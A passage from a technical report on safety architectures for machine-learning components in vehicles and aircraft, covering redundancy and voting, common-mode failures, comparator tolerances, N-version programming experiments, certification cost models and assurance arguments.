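| Dual self-checking pair | Continues on the other pair | Stops if the failure is in the active pair | 3–4 | Random hardware |
| Three versions with a voter | Continues | Stops if the voter has excluded the failed version | 3–4 | Random hardware and systematic |

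The dual pair covers only hardware faults because all four channels may run the same software. If that software is wrong, both pairs produce the same wrong answer and nothing triggers the switch. Even the three-version pattern does not cover design faults that appear in every version.

The voter needs the same criticality level as the function because the voter could corrupt a correct result. The catalogue's three-version pattern has only one voter, but a critical function on a large aeroplane, where no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, would need more than one.

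Designers should also check what a source means by its notation. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki call the self-checking pair "2-of-2" because it runs only when both channels agree, but they note that IEC 61508 calls the same arrangement 1oo2 because either channel can stop it.

### How shared errors limit the benefit

Suppose three channels are each wrong once in 1,000 demands, so p = 10⁻³, and each either gives the right answer or the same wrong one. If their errors are independent, the probability of a wrong majority is

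3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 3 in a million.

Now suppose that all the channels share a fraction β of their errors, and the rest are independent. The probability becomes approximately

βp + 3(1 − β)²p².

If β is 10%, the shared errors contribute 10⁻⁴ and the independent ones about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The voter passes a wrong answer about once in 10,000 demands, 34 times the rate calculated by assuming independent errors.

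| Share of errors common to all channels | Wrong outputs passed by a pair, per million demands | Wrong majorities among three channels, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 11 | 13 |
| 10% | 101 | 102 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding channels cannot reduce the errors that all channels share. With β at 10%, even a hundred channels would be wrong together once in 10,000 demands, a tenfold improvement on one channel. Moving up one level of severity in aviation requires a hundredfold improvement. To achieve that, the three channels could share no more than about 0.7% of their errors.

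The pair passes fewer wrong outputs than the majority vote, but it stops much more often. If its channels err independently, they disagree about twice in 1,000 demands, so the function stops about twice as often as a single channel would be wrong.

### Agreement between outputs that never match

Two correct channels rarely produce identical numbers. In an experiment that preceded Knight and Leveson's, programs performed the same calculation in different orders, and tiny rounding differences made some appear to have failed. Bounding boxes and trajectories differ much more between channels, so the comparator needs a tolerance.

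Suppose two channels estimate how far a parked vehicle sticks out into a car's lane, and each channel's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between two healthy channels has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28 metres. The comparator checks them ten times a second. The last column below shows how often it accepts the pair when one channel has an additional error of 1 metre.

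| Tolerance | False disagreements | 1-metre errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | about 2,800 an hour | 4% |
| 1.0 m | about 15 an hour | 50% |
| 1.5 m | about one in 240 hours | 96% |

Designers should start from the size of error that the vehicle can handle. If the planner keeps only a metre of clearance, a tolerance of 1.5 metres is useless, however few false disagreements it causes. More accurate channels reduce both false disagreements and missed errors. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in each channel and a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the comparator would raise about 15 false disagreements an hour and accept only 0.02% of the 1-metre errors.

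As with a monitor's alarms, acting only on lasting disagreement reduces false stops but delays the response. If the comparator waits for three disagreements in a row, a car at 20 m/s covers 4 metres between the first and the third.

The channels must also describe the same moment. If one uses an image taken 50 milliseconds after the other's, a car travelling at 20 m/s moves a metre in that time, so two perfect distance estimates will differ by a metre. The comparator can correct for this if both channels timestamp their outputs accurately. Fenn and colleagues expect timing and synchronisation problems even when the monitored models are parts of one function.

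#### Boxes

To compare two lists of boxes, the comparator must first match the boxes that belong to the same object. An unmatched box means that one channel has missed an object or the other has detected one that isn't there. For matched boxes, the comparator can require a minimum intersection over union (IoU).

A fixed IoU threshold is stricter for small boxes. A horizontal shift of 10 pixels between two boxes 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of 90/110, or 0.82. The same shift between boxes 20 pixels wide gives 10/30, or 0.33. Most false disagreements will therefore concern distant objects, whose boxes are small.

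The threshold also has to allow for errors in both channels. Suppose a box is acceptable if its IoU with the true box is at least a. Because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, two acceptable boxes must have an IoU of at least 2a − 1 with each other. For a = 0.8, this minimum is 0.6, which occurs when one box covers the left 80% of an object and the other covers the right 80%. In that case, a threshold above 0.6 would sometimes reject two acceptable boxes.

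But if the comparator accepts an IoU of 0.6 and only one box is acceptable, the other box's IoU with the true box may be as low as 0.4. Under the enlargement formula, that box would have to grow by a factor of 2/0.4 − 1 = 4 to be sure of covering the object. If the channels normally achieve an IoU of 0.9 with the true box, the threshold can be 0.8. The worst accepted box then has an IoU of 0.7 with the true box, and the factor falls to 1.86.

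#### Trajectories

Trajectories are harder to compare because two very different ones can both be correct. If one planner passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the comparator reports a disagreement even though both paths are safe. Averaging the two paths would send the vehicle into the obstacle.

When three channels each output a single number, such as speed, the voter can take the middle value, which lies within the range of the two healthy channels' values if only one channel is faulty. The voter needs a tolerance only to decide when to exclude a channel. Taking the middle value at each point along three trajectories works less well, because the resulting path may be one that no planner checked.

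Designers can instead compare obstacle positions and give the agreed list to one planner, but the planner is then a single channel. They can also check each trajectory against fixed safety limits, which is monitoring rather than comparison.

### Evidence from independently written programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

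Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33 for 99% confidence.

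The shared failures occurred across universities, and about half the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The researchers attributed both mistakes to gaps in the students' mathematics rather than to the specification.

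The results still show a substantial benefit from redundancy. Averages over every possible pair and trio of programs follow from the published counts:

| Arrangement | Failures per million tests if independent | Actual failures per million tests |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair | 0.4 | 13 |
| At least two programs in a trio | 1.1 | 37 |

On average, a trio was about 19 times better than a single program, but it would have been more than 600 times better if the programs had failed independently. The 19-fold improvement corresponds to a β of about 5% in the formula above. The programs differed widely, and one caused half of all the failures.

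Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. They advised against using N-version programming in life-critical systems until more evidence was available, but they did not conclude that it was useless.

AI coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used agents from five vendors to write 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages. The 21 programs that failed the acceptance test were not repaired.

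| Programs | Inputs with several failures, expected if independent | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but their failures coincided far more often than independent failures would. Changing the programming language barely affected the number of coincident failures. The common specification may have contributed in both experiments, but no known published study tests this, according to Shape of Code.

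### From programs to trained networks

These experiments tested written programs, so they do not provide a value of β for neural networks. Their main lesson still applies, because some inputs are harder than others for every channel.

Suppose that 5% of pedestrians are hard to see, perhaps because they are distant and dark. Two detectors each miss 18% of these and 0.1% of the others, so each misses about 1% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives one joint miss in 10,000 pedestrians. But even if the detectors share no design mistake and err independently within each group, they jointly miss 0.18 × 0.18, or 3.2%, of the hard cases, which is about 16 in 10,000 of all pedestrians.

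Networks also have their own common causes of failure. The training images and labelling instructions serve as the specification. If both training sets lack people in wheelchairs, or both sets of labels leave out people who are partly hidden, networks with different architectures may learn the same gap. Such gaps would add to the shared weaknesses that concern Serban.

Developers can measure the dependence by running both detectors on the same labelled images. With 100,000 pedestrians, they would expect about 10 joint misses if the errors were independent and about 160 in the example above. Counting joint misses gives the pair's failure rate directly, so developers do not need to assume independence. But to show with 95% confidence that joint misses occur less than once in 100,000 pedestrians, they would need 300,000 independent examples without a joint miss. At still lower rates, where testing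 becomes impractical, they have to assume independence and cannot check it statistically.

### A driverless freight train with six channels

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the benefit of several perception channels for a driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. The dangerous failure is reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper sets the tolerable rate of this failure at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3.

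The basic module has two channels, preferably one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other. The voter reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. If both report a distance, it uses the shorter one. It raises an error if the channels disagree for a long time.

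This voter avoids the tolerance problem by choosing the more cautious answer. The method works only for outputs where the cautious answer is obvious and the train can act on it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and cite reports that neither conventional nor learned image classification currently achieves less than 2%. If the misses are independent, both channels in a module miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time (0.04²). With the paper's assumption of two situations a day with an obstacle or degraded images, one module fails about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is more than a thousand times the tolerable rate. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

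They therefore combine three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. All six channels must miss an obstacle for the system to fail. The calculated rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times better than required.

Nearly all of this improvement depends on the modules failing independently. At two demands a day, the tolerable rate is about 1.2 misses per million demands. Each module misses 1,600 per million, so the design fails its target if all three modules share more than about one in 1,300 of those misses. If they share 10%, the rate rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 100 times the limit.

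Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels in a module are independent. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that mattered to each channel's decision, and a chi-square test then checks whether the two sets are statistically related. If they are, developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test.

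Even a good result would not show that misses are independent, as the calculation requires, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object on a dark track. The designers would have to show independence between all three modules as well as within each one. To demonstrate the tolerable rate directly, they would need about 2.5 million independent encounters with obstacles and no joint miss.

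Weather can degrade all the channels at once, since fog affects every camera. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise that its images are degraded and stop the train. They also suggest adding radar and laser scanners.

The calculation leaves out unnecessary stops. If each of the six channels independently reports a false obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the train brakes for no reason about once in 167 hours. This is tolerable for a freight train on a quiet line but more disruptive on a busy one.

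Another obstacle is that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and the errors of a trained network are systematic. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certifying the detector under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which lets the analysis include residual errors from imperfect training. Their paper shows that imperfect channels could reach SIL 3 if they fail independently, but gives no evidence that such channels exist.

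### Choosing what to make different

| What differs | Errors the difference can separate | Errors the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Accidents of training, weaknesses of one architecture | Gaps and wrong labels in the common data, poor images |
| Training data | Gaps in one collection, mistakes by one group of labellers | Rare situations missing from both, common labelling instructions, poor images |
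| Sensor | Glare, darkness, a dirty lens | Heavy snow, hidden objects, a wrong definition of an obstacle |
| Method | Errors of learned recognition, if the other channel uses a conventional rule | Errors in a common sensor, map or specification |

Changing only the model is easiest but gives the weakest argument, because the networks still learn everything from the same images. The level C runway sign classifier by Dmitriev and colleagues is a self-checking pair of this general type, with two different networks. Collecting separate data for each network strengthens the argument, especially if different people also define the categories and label the images.

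Using a different sensor has a clearer physical basis, because engineers can explain why a camera fails in darkness but a laser scanner does not, and can test each sensor in rain and snow. However, both sensors must be able to detect what matters, so a laser scanner is unsuitable for recognizing red lights.

A conventional channel with its own sensor supports the strongest claim, because engineers can analyse when it works and develop it to a high standard using the usual methods. If the channel is simple enough to be entirely free of faults, they can also make a probability argument that does not require the channels to fail independently.

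Under the allocation rules, two diverse level C networks could in principle support a level B function if they belonged to separate AI constituents, the comparator was at level B, and EASA accepted the reduction. Voting between level C networks cannot support a level A function, however many networks there are, and EASA currently accepts no learned component above level C.

Adding one conventional channel to a majority vote does not prevent the networks' joint errors from causing a catastrophic failure. Suppose a conventional channel at level A votes with two networks at level C. If both networks miss an obstacle, they outvote the channel that detected it. The failure then occurs without any error in a level A member, which ARP4754A does not allow.

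In a self-checking pair, by contrast, the conventional channel can block any wrong output from the network. A level A channel paired with a level C network satisfies the allocation rule, provided the two are independent, the comparator is also at level A, and the function can stop safely. If the function has to continue, the conventional channel can take over after a disagreement, which turns the pair into a main function with a monitor and fallback.

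For obstacle detection, designers can also use the freight train's cautious rule and stop if either channel finds an obstacle. The conventional channel must still meet the safety requirement by itself. The network can only add detections, so it may find obstacles that the conventional channel misses, but it also causes more false stops.

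## Counting the cost of each pattern

Several patterns may satisfy the same safety requirement at very different costs. Over the life of a fleet, the cost of a pattern is roughly

total cost = D + N·h + n·u + s·c.

- D is the effort of developing and certifying every component once.
- N is the number of vehicles, and h is the cost of the extra hardware in each one, including the computing time and power it needs.
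- n is the number of model updates, and u is the effort of repeating the assurance after each update.
- s is the number of unnecessary stops that false alarms cause, and c is the cost of one stop.

The formula leaves out lost performance, such as the lower speed a car needs if its monitor has to switch early. A learned component may also lower h, though the memory savings of the hybrid collision-avoidance system seem small compared with those from better compression of its tables.

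### Effort at each level

The most direct figures for D are rates of writing code. The blog post *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018) takes the following rates from a report on aviation radios that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, hosts. The last column is calculated from these rates.

| DAL | Lines of code per day | Days for 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 83–333 |
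| B | 8–20 | 50–125 |
| C | 15–40 | 25–67 |
| D | 25–64 | 16–40 |

At the midpoints of these ranges, a line of code takes about 3.7 times as much effort at level A as at level C.

Other estimates show a much smaller difference. Solcept's *What is the Development Effort?*, a guide by an engineering firm, suggests multiplying the effort of ordinary product development by 5 for levels D and C and by 7 for levels B and A. By that rule, level A takes only 1.4 times as much effort as level C. In the estimates Solcept collected, level B takes 1.3 to 2.2 times as much effort as level D. Solcept sells development services and offers its factors only as a rule of thumb.

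Experts estimated that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the cost of development, according to *Software development cost related to different SILs in an agile development environment* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Haugset, 2015). Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki cite this estimate and derive three sets of multipliers from the estimates collected in that paper, setting the cost of a function with no safety requirement to 1. They extrapolated the values for SIL 4.

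| Basis of the multipliers | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | Step from SIL 2 to SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myklebust and colleagues' own estimates | 1.13 | 2.25 | 5.18 | 9.06 | 2.3 times |
| Klosterman's estimates | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 2.35 | 1.4 times |
| Ratios for DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 1.7 times |

Certification overhead is commonly put at 25 to 100% of project cost. *Design Optimization of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Tămaş–Selicean and Pop, 2015) attributes this figure to a 2010 white paper on DO-178B by IBM Rational, which sold software development tools. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, by the consultancy AFuzion, puts the overhead of DO-178B at 20 to 40%. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification cost Rockwell Collins more than product development for the first time,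 partly because of hurdles to approval in several countries.

Adding this overhead to the multipliers would double-count the extra reviews, tests and documents that certification requires. The overhead also applies to a whole project, so designers cannot use it to estimate how much they would save by moving one component to a lower level.

None of these figures covers collecting and labelling data or training and testing a network. They are more useful for the conventional parts of a pattern, such as a rule-based monitor, but may be too low even there. Solcept warns that its factors are optimistic for projects with little safety functionality, because processes and documents take a larger share of the effort. A 500-line monitor may therefore cost more than half as much as a 1,000-line one.

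### Choosing the pattern and the processors together

The pattern with the lowest estimated cost may need too many processors or run too slowly. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki built SafeDSE to choose the pattern, the processors and the schedule in one search.

The designer describes the program as a network of functions that pass data, and specifies each function's required SIL and its execution time on each type of processor. The designer also supplies processor prices, the faults to protect against and the longest acceptable time between successive results (the period). SafeDSE then builds one large graph containing every component of every suitable pattern. For each function, a constraint solver selects one pattern, assigns its components to processor cores and sets the order in which each core runs them. Components of the patterns not selected take no time and add no cost.

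The solver has to respect three sets of rules:

- Placement rules keep components apart where the pattern requires it.
- Mixing rules require all software on a core to meet the highest SIL present, unless the core has certified partitioning. Sharing a core can therefore save hardware but increase development effort.
- Timing rules ensure that the program can produce results at the required rate.

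The timing rules explain why some patterns are too slow. Components can form a loop in which each waits for another's result. If T is the total execution time around the loop, k is the number of results that can be in progress at once, and μ is the period, then

T ≤ kμ.

In one test program, a SIL 3 function takes 170 time units. In a self-checking pair, the second channel has to return its result before the next cycle, so with k = 1 the pair needs a period of at least 170 + 170 = 340 units. With a checker that runs in 30% of the function's time, the minimum is 170 + 51 = 221 units. Another function in the program already requires a period of 235 units, so the checker does not lengthen the program's period, while the pair lengthens it by 45%.

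The catalogue gives the SIL range in which the solver may use each pattern. The last column below follows from the execution times assumed in the experiments. A checker or voter takes 30% as long as the function, and a full copy takes as long as the function on the same type of core.

| Pattern | SIL range | Faults covered | Computing time relative to the function alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0–1 | None | 1.0 |
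| Backup that takes over | 0–1 | Random hardware | 2.0 |
| Checker on the same core | 1–2 | Systematic | 1.3 |
| Checker on another core | 1–2 | Random hardware | 1.3 |
| Checker on another type of core, with separate power and clock | 1–2 | Both | 1.3 |
| Checker at the function's full SIL, with separate power and clock | 3 | Random hardware | 1.3 |
| Two checkers that also check each other | 3–4 | Both | 1.6 |
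| Self-checking pair | 3–4 | Both | 2.0 |
| Dual self-checking pair | 3–4 | Random hardware | 4.0 |
| Three versions with a voter | 3–4 | Both | 3.3 |

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki took these ranges as inputs from the literature on patterns and did not test them in their experiments. They call the SIL 1 limit for an unprotected function the most consequential number in the catalogue.

### The result on nine test cases

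Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki compared the joint search with simpler rules on nine test cases, which were eight variants of a speech-processing program and one image filter. Four of the rules fixed the pattern for each function before assigning processors. Another assigned the original functions to processors and then added the patterns.

They ran each rule without a time limit and with limits from 1 to 2 times the shortest period the joint search could achieve.

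| Rule | Cases with no workable design at the shortest period | Largest extra cost when a design existed, at any limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern with the fewest components | 6 of 9 | 0.9% |
| Pattern covering the most faults | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| Pattern with the least added computing time | 0 | 30.8% |
| Pattern with the least added cost | 2 of 9 | 0% |
| Processors first, patterns afterwards | 2 of 9 | 4.6% |
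| Joint search | 0 | 0% |

Every rule that fixed the pattern first sometimes produced a design that was infeasible or more expensive. The infeasible designs used self-checking pairs, which were too slow. The rule that minimised computing time avoided this problem by choosing two checkers, in some cases where a pair would have been cheaper. Two checkers run faster than a second full channel but add one more component to develop.

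The advantage of the joint search depends on the assumptions about timing and price. When the researchers allowed two cycles for a verdict, k became 2 and the self-checking pair needed a period of only 170 units. Every rule then found a workable design, and the least-cost rule always matched the joint search. It did so again in a separate version where diverse development cost extra and the checked function could have a lower SIL. A designer could therefore start with the cheapest pattern, check its timing and try the next cheapest if it is too slow. With many functions, trying every combination by hand soon becomes impractical.

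The experiments also show that using fewer cores can raise the cost of a design. In one case with hardware faults, the cheapest design used five cores and cost 3,349 units. Limiting it to two cores raised the cost to 5,506 units, mainly because functions with low SILs then had to meet the higher SILs of their neighbours. No design worked on one core, because the placement rules for hardware faults require at least two.

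Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki call their prices illustrative, and the execution times in the speech-processing cases are placeholders rather than measurements. The solver proved that its design was the cheapest for all ten random programs with 8 or 16 functions, but for only two of the five programs with 24 functions.

SafeDSE also does not study learned components, and its cost model leaves out training data, model updates and false alarms. It is good evidence that timing and processor sharing can change which pattern is cheapest, but its prices do not show what a pattern built around a neural network would cost.

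### The assumption behind a cheap monitor

Monitored designs are usually cheap because the monitor is much simpler than the function it protects. When a level A monitor protects a level C function, the designer pays to meet level A only for the small monitor, not for the larger function.

SafeDSE assumes that a checker runs in 30% of the time of the function it checks. It gives every component the same basic development cost, so a checker costs as much to develop as the function if both have the same SIL. Equal development cost is reasonable for a complex checker but probably too pessimistic for one that only compares a steering angle with a limit.

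The assumption can fail for perception, because a monitor that has to repeat the network's task may be as complex as the network. Fenn and colleagues note that even adding checks for the parts of the operating domain where a network performs badly can make the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

### A comparison in invented units

The following comparison uses invented numbers to show how complex a monitor can become before it stops saving effort. Suppose an aircraft function needs level A, and developing it would take 100 units of effort at level C, 200 at level B and 500 at level A. Let m be the size of the monitor relative to the function, so that a monitor with m = 0.1 takes 50 units at level A. The fallback is one-fifth the size of the function, and the switch and the comparator are each one-twentieth.

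| Design | Components | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Function at A: 500 | 500 |
| Monitor and fallback | Function at C: 100; monitor at A: 500m; fallback at A: 100; switch at A: 25 | 225 + 500m |
| Two diverse channels | Two functions at B: 400; comparator at A: 25 | 425 |

Only the cost of the monitored design changes with m:

| Size of the monitor, m | Monitored design | Cheapest design |
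|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 250 | Monitor and fallback |
| 0.20 | 325 | Monitor and fallback |
| 0.40 | 425 | Tie between monitor and fallback and two diverse channels |
| 0.55 | 500 | Two diverse channels; the monitored design now costs as much as a single channel |
| 1.00 | 725 | Two diverse channels |

The monitored design is the cheapest until the monitor reaches 40% of the size of the function. Above 55%, it is the most expensive. If m is 1, the designer has developed a level A component as complex as the original function. That component might be able to perform the function itself, which would make a separate level C channel unnecessary.

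Only the monitored design has a fallback, so the three designs do not provide the same service. Adding the same fallback to the pair would raise its cost to 525 units, making the monitored design cheaper than the pair for m below 0.6.

Under EASA's current limits, a learned function could at most use the monitored design. The other two rows therefore show the cost of conventional software, if it can perform the function.

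### How the level A premium changes the ranking

The ranking also depends on how much more level A costs than level C. Let a be the ratio between them. The monitored design then costs 100 + 100a(m + 0.25) units and the single channel costs 100a, so they cost the same when

m = 0.75 − 1/a.

| Basis of the ratio | Level A effort relative to level C, a | Monitor size at which the costs are equal, m |
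|---|---|---|
| Invented units above | 5.0 | 0.55 |
| Midpoints of the lines-per-day figures | 3.7 | 0.48 |
| Solcept's factors | 1.4 | 0.04 |

With Solcept's factors, the monitored design saves effort only if the monitor is less than 4% of the size of the function. A designer who wants to justify a monitor by the effort it saves should therefore estimate the ratio from their own company's past projects. If the function is learned and nobody can develop it to level A, the monitor may be necessary even if it saves no effort.

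Leaving aside the comparator, two level B channels take less effort than one level A channel only if the level A channel takes more than twice as much effort as each level B channel. The midpoints of the lines-per-day figures give a ratio of about 1.9, so the pair would take slightly more effort than the single channel.

### Costs that depend on the fleet

Developers pay for development once but for extra hardware in every vehicle. In the invented example, a monitor with m = 0.05 saves 250 units compared with the single channel. If its separate processor costs 0.005 units per vehicle, the saving disappears after 50,000 vehicles. A carmaker could build that many in a few months, though an aircraft manufacturer may never reach that number. Tămaş–Selicean and Pop therefore let functions with different SILs share a partition when extra hardware would be too expensive for a mass-market product,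 even though the less critical functions then need more development effort.

SafeDSE shows that this trade-off depends strongly on the effort estimates. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki raised all hardware prices for a version of the speech program without protective patterns, which has about the same effect as building more vehicles. With Klosterman's multipliers, a single core became cheapest when hardware cost eight times as much. With the other two sets of multipliers, three cores remained cheapest even at 16 times the original price.

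Model updates add a cost that conventional software projects may underestimate. *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software* (Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues) explains that many safety standards require developers to analyse the impact of a change before they modify a certified system. For a learned component, developers also have to test the new model and may have to measure the monitor's coverage again.

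Suppose each update repeats 40% of the effort for every retrained component. Updating the monitored design takes 40 units plus the effort of measuring coverage. Retraining both channels of the pair would take 160 units, if a regulator accepted learned channels at level B. If measuring coverage takes 10 units, the monitored design saves 110 units per update, and after three updates it would have taken less total effort than the pair, even with a monitor as large as the function. If measuring coverage takes 120 units, the monitored design saves nothing per update. The measurement is more likely to take 10 units for a simple rule and 120 for a perception monitor.

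False alarms can cost more than everything else. Suppose the fleet operates for a million hours over its life, and each false stop costs 0.01 units. One false stop per 1,000 hours adds 10 units to the total, but one every ten hours adds 1,000, more than the development effort of any design in the comparison. At that rate, a more accurate monitor would be worth another 200 units if it reduced false stops by more than a fifth.

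## Building the assurance argument for each pattern

The cheapest pattern is useless if its designers cannot convince a regulator that it is safe. They do this with an assurance argument, or safety case, which connects a claim about the system to the evidence for it. Four kinds of evidence can support the claim:

- A controlled development process shows that developers searched for mistakes methodically. It builds confidence in a component but gives no failure rate.
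- A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody tested. It is worth little if the assumptions are false.
- Statistical testing gives a failure rate with a stated confidence if the tests resemble service. The lowest rates take too many hours to demonstrate.
- Checks during operation, such as monitors, respond to the conditions the system actually meets. Records of these checks can also reveal that an earlier claim was wrong, but only once the system is in use.

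Assessors can combine process evidence with testing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They suggest that an assessor could use development evidence to form an initial degree of belief in a learned sensor, then raise or lower that belief based on trials.

Suppose a review of the process leaves an assessor 90% sure that a network fails once in 100,000 hours. If the only alternative is that it fails once in 1,000 hours, then 3,000 hours of testing without a failure raise the assessor's confidence to 99.4%. But if the alternative is one failure in 30,000 hours, the same test raises it only to 90.6%, because a network of that quality would probably pass too. The final confidence depends heavily on the failure rate the assessor assumes for a poor network. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore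 point to conservative Bayesian methods, which avoid assumptions that favour the system.

### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is the part of the controlled process that deals with data and training. It belongs to AI assurance, one of EASA's four building blocks for trustworthy AI. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the other three are trustworthiness analysis, human factors and safety risk mitigation.

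NASA's study of the evidence needed for certification is Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. It concentrates on networks that developers train on labelled data and then freeze, and recommends evidence from each stage of development:

- Requirements: developers define the operational design domain, the network's task and its required performance, and check that these are complete and consistent.
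- Data: they show that the data are relevant, accurate, complete and representative of the domain, and that the training process never used the test data.
- Training: they justify the choice of network and training algorithm, and measure performance on the test data.
- Implementation: they repeat the measurements on the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, because conversion can change the network's behaviour.
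- Integration: they test the component within the larger system.

Generalisability is one of the two most important properties of the trained network. It is the network's ability to perform as required on inputs from its domain that were not used in development. Developers estimate it by comparing error rates on the training and test data. If a network misclassifies 1% of training images and 3% of test images, the gap is two percentage points. These results predict performance in service only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter.

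A system is robust if it keeps behaving as intended when its input changes by a limited amount. A classifier cannot be robust everywhere, because its output has to change somewhere between an image with a sign and one without. Developers must therefore specify where they require robustness and how large a change the network should tolerate.

Learning assurance does not by itself show that a network meets its safety target. Besides the lack of traceability, Agogino and colleagues point out that common performance measures, such as average error, do not translate readily into safety objectives. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a claim, plausible in 2021, that a detector correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence. A safety case for a critical function needs a much lower failure rate, stated per hour or per demand and with higher confidence.

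Agogino and colleagues do not specify how much evidence each criticality level requires. Developers can use the paper's list to find missing evidence, but not to show that a network meets level C.

### What designers can prove, measure or only argue

Architectural patterns move much of the assurance burden from the network to parts that engineers can analyse. Each pattern still depends on an assumption that proof and testing cannot fully confirm.

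| Pattern | Designers can prove | They can measure | They can only argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | For small networks, that limited input changes do not alter the answer | Failure rates that are not too low | That the tests represent service |
| Monitor | That the monitor applies its rule correctly | Errors caught and false alarms | That the rule covers every dangerous error |
| Backup | That a conventional backup meets its specification | How often it takes over successfully | That the main function will report its own failures |
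| Run-time assurance | That the fallback can recover a modelled vehicle from every permitted state | Switching delays and sensor errors | That the model and the monitored conditions are complete |
| Value overriding | That the software applies the uncertainty limit | How well reported uncertainties match actual errors | That they will still match in new conditions |
| Box enlargement | That the box covers the object if the overlap exceeds a minimum | Overlap and missed objects in test images | That the overlap stays above the minimum in service |
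| Command filter | That a modelled vehicle stays within its limits | How far the real vehicle overshoots | That the model is accurate enough in all conditions |
| Resource partitioning | That one program cannot write to another's memory | Delays under heavy load | That no untested load causes a longer delay |
| Input partitioning | That a network matches its reference in the verified regions | How often each channel is in use | That the reference itself is correct |
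| Comparison and voting | That the comparator or voter follows its rule | Joint errors, if they are not too rare | That joint errors are rare enough when testing cannot show it |

The last column matters most when comparing patterns. A command filter requires an argument about the vehicle's motion, which engineers understand well and can test on the vehicle, whereas voting between networks requires one about rare errors that the networks make together, for which there is no comparable theory.

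### A short argument for a monitored function

Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument for a monitored function into claims about the learned sensor, the guards (their name for monitors) and the recovery action. They add a side claim to explain why these three claims are enough to support the top claim. They recommend conventional software for the guards and recovery, because these parts need more assurance than the network.

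To illustrate this structure with invented numbers, consider an aircraft that a network steers along a taxiway. The guard measures the distance to the taxiway's edge and applies the brakes if the aircraft gets too close. Suppose leaving the taxiway is a hazardous failure condition.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Top claim: wrong steering takes the aircraft off the taxiway at most once in 10 million hours | The four claims below |
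| Network: it issues a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours | Learning-assurance records; 3,000 representative hours without a dangerous command |
| Guard: it misses at most one dangerous command in 20,000 | Proof that the software applies the distance limit; measured position errors; fault tests |
| Recovery: the brakes act too late or fail at most once in 20,000 alarms | Stopping-distance calculation; tests on dry and wet taxiways; brake reliability records |
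| Side claim: the other three claims are sufficient | Hazard analysis; analysis of causes that could affect several parts |

The rates combine as

10⁻³ × (1/20,000 + 1/20,000) = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The guard and recovery rates must hold where the network fails, which may include fog or ice. Demonstrating either rate by testing alone would take about 60,000 successful trials, so most of the support has to come from proof and service records for the conventional parts.

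Doubts about the claims also accumulate. If an assessor has a 5% doubt about each of the four supporting claims, the doubt about the top claim could be as high as 20%.

### Defeaters and replies

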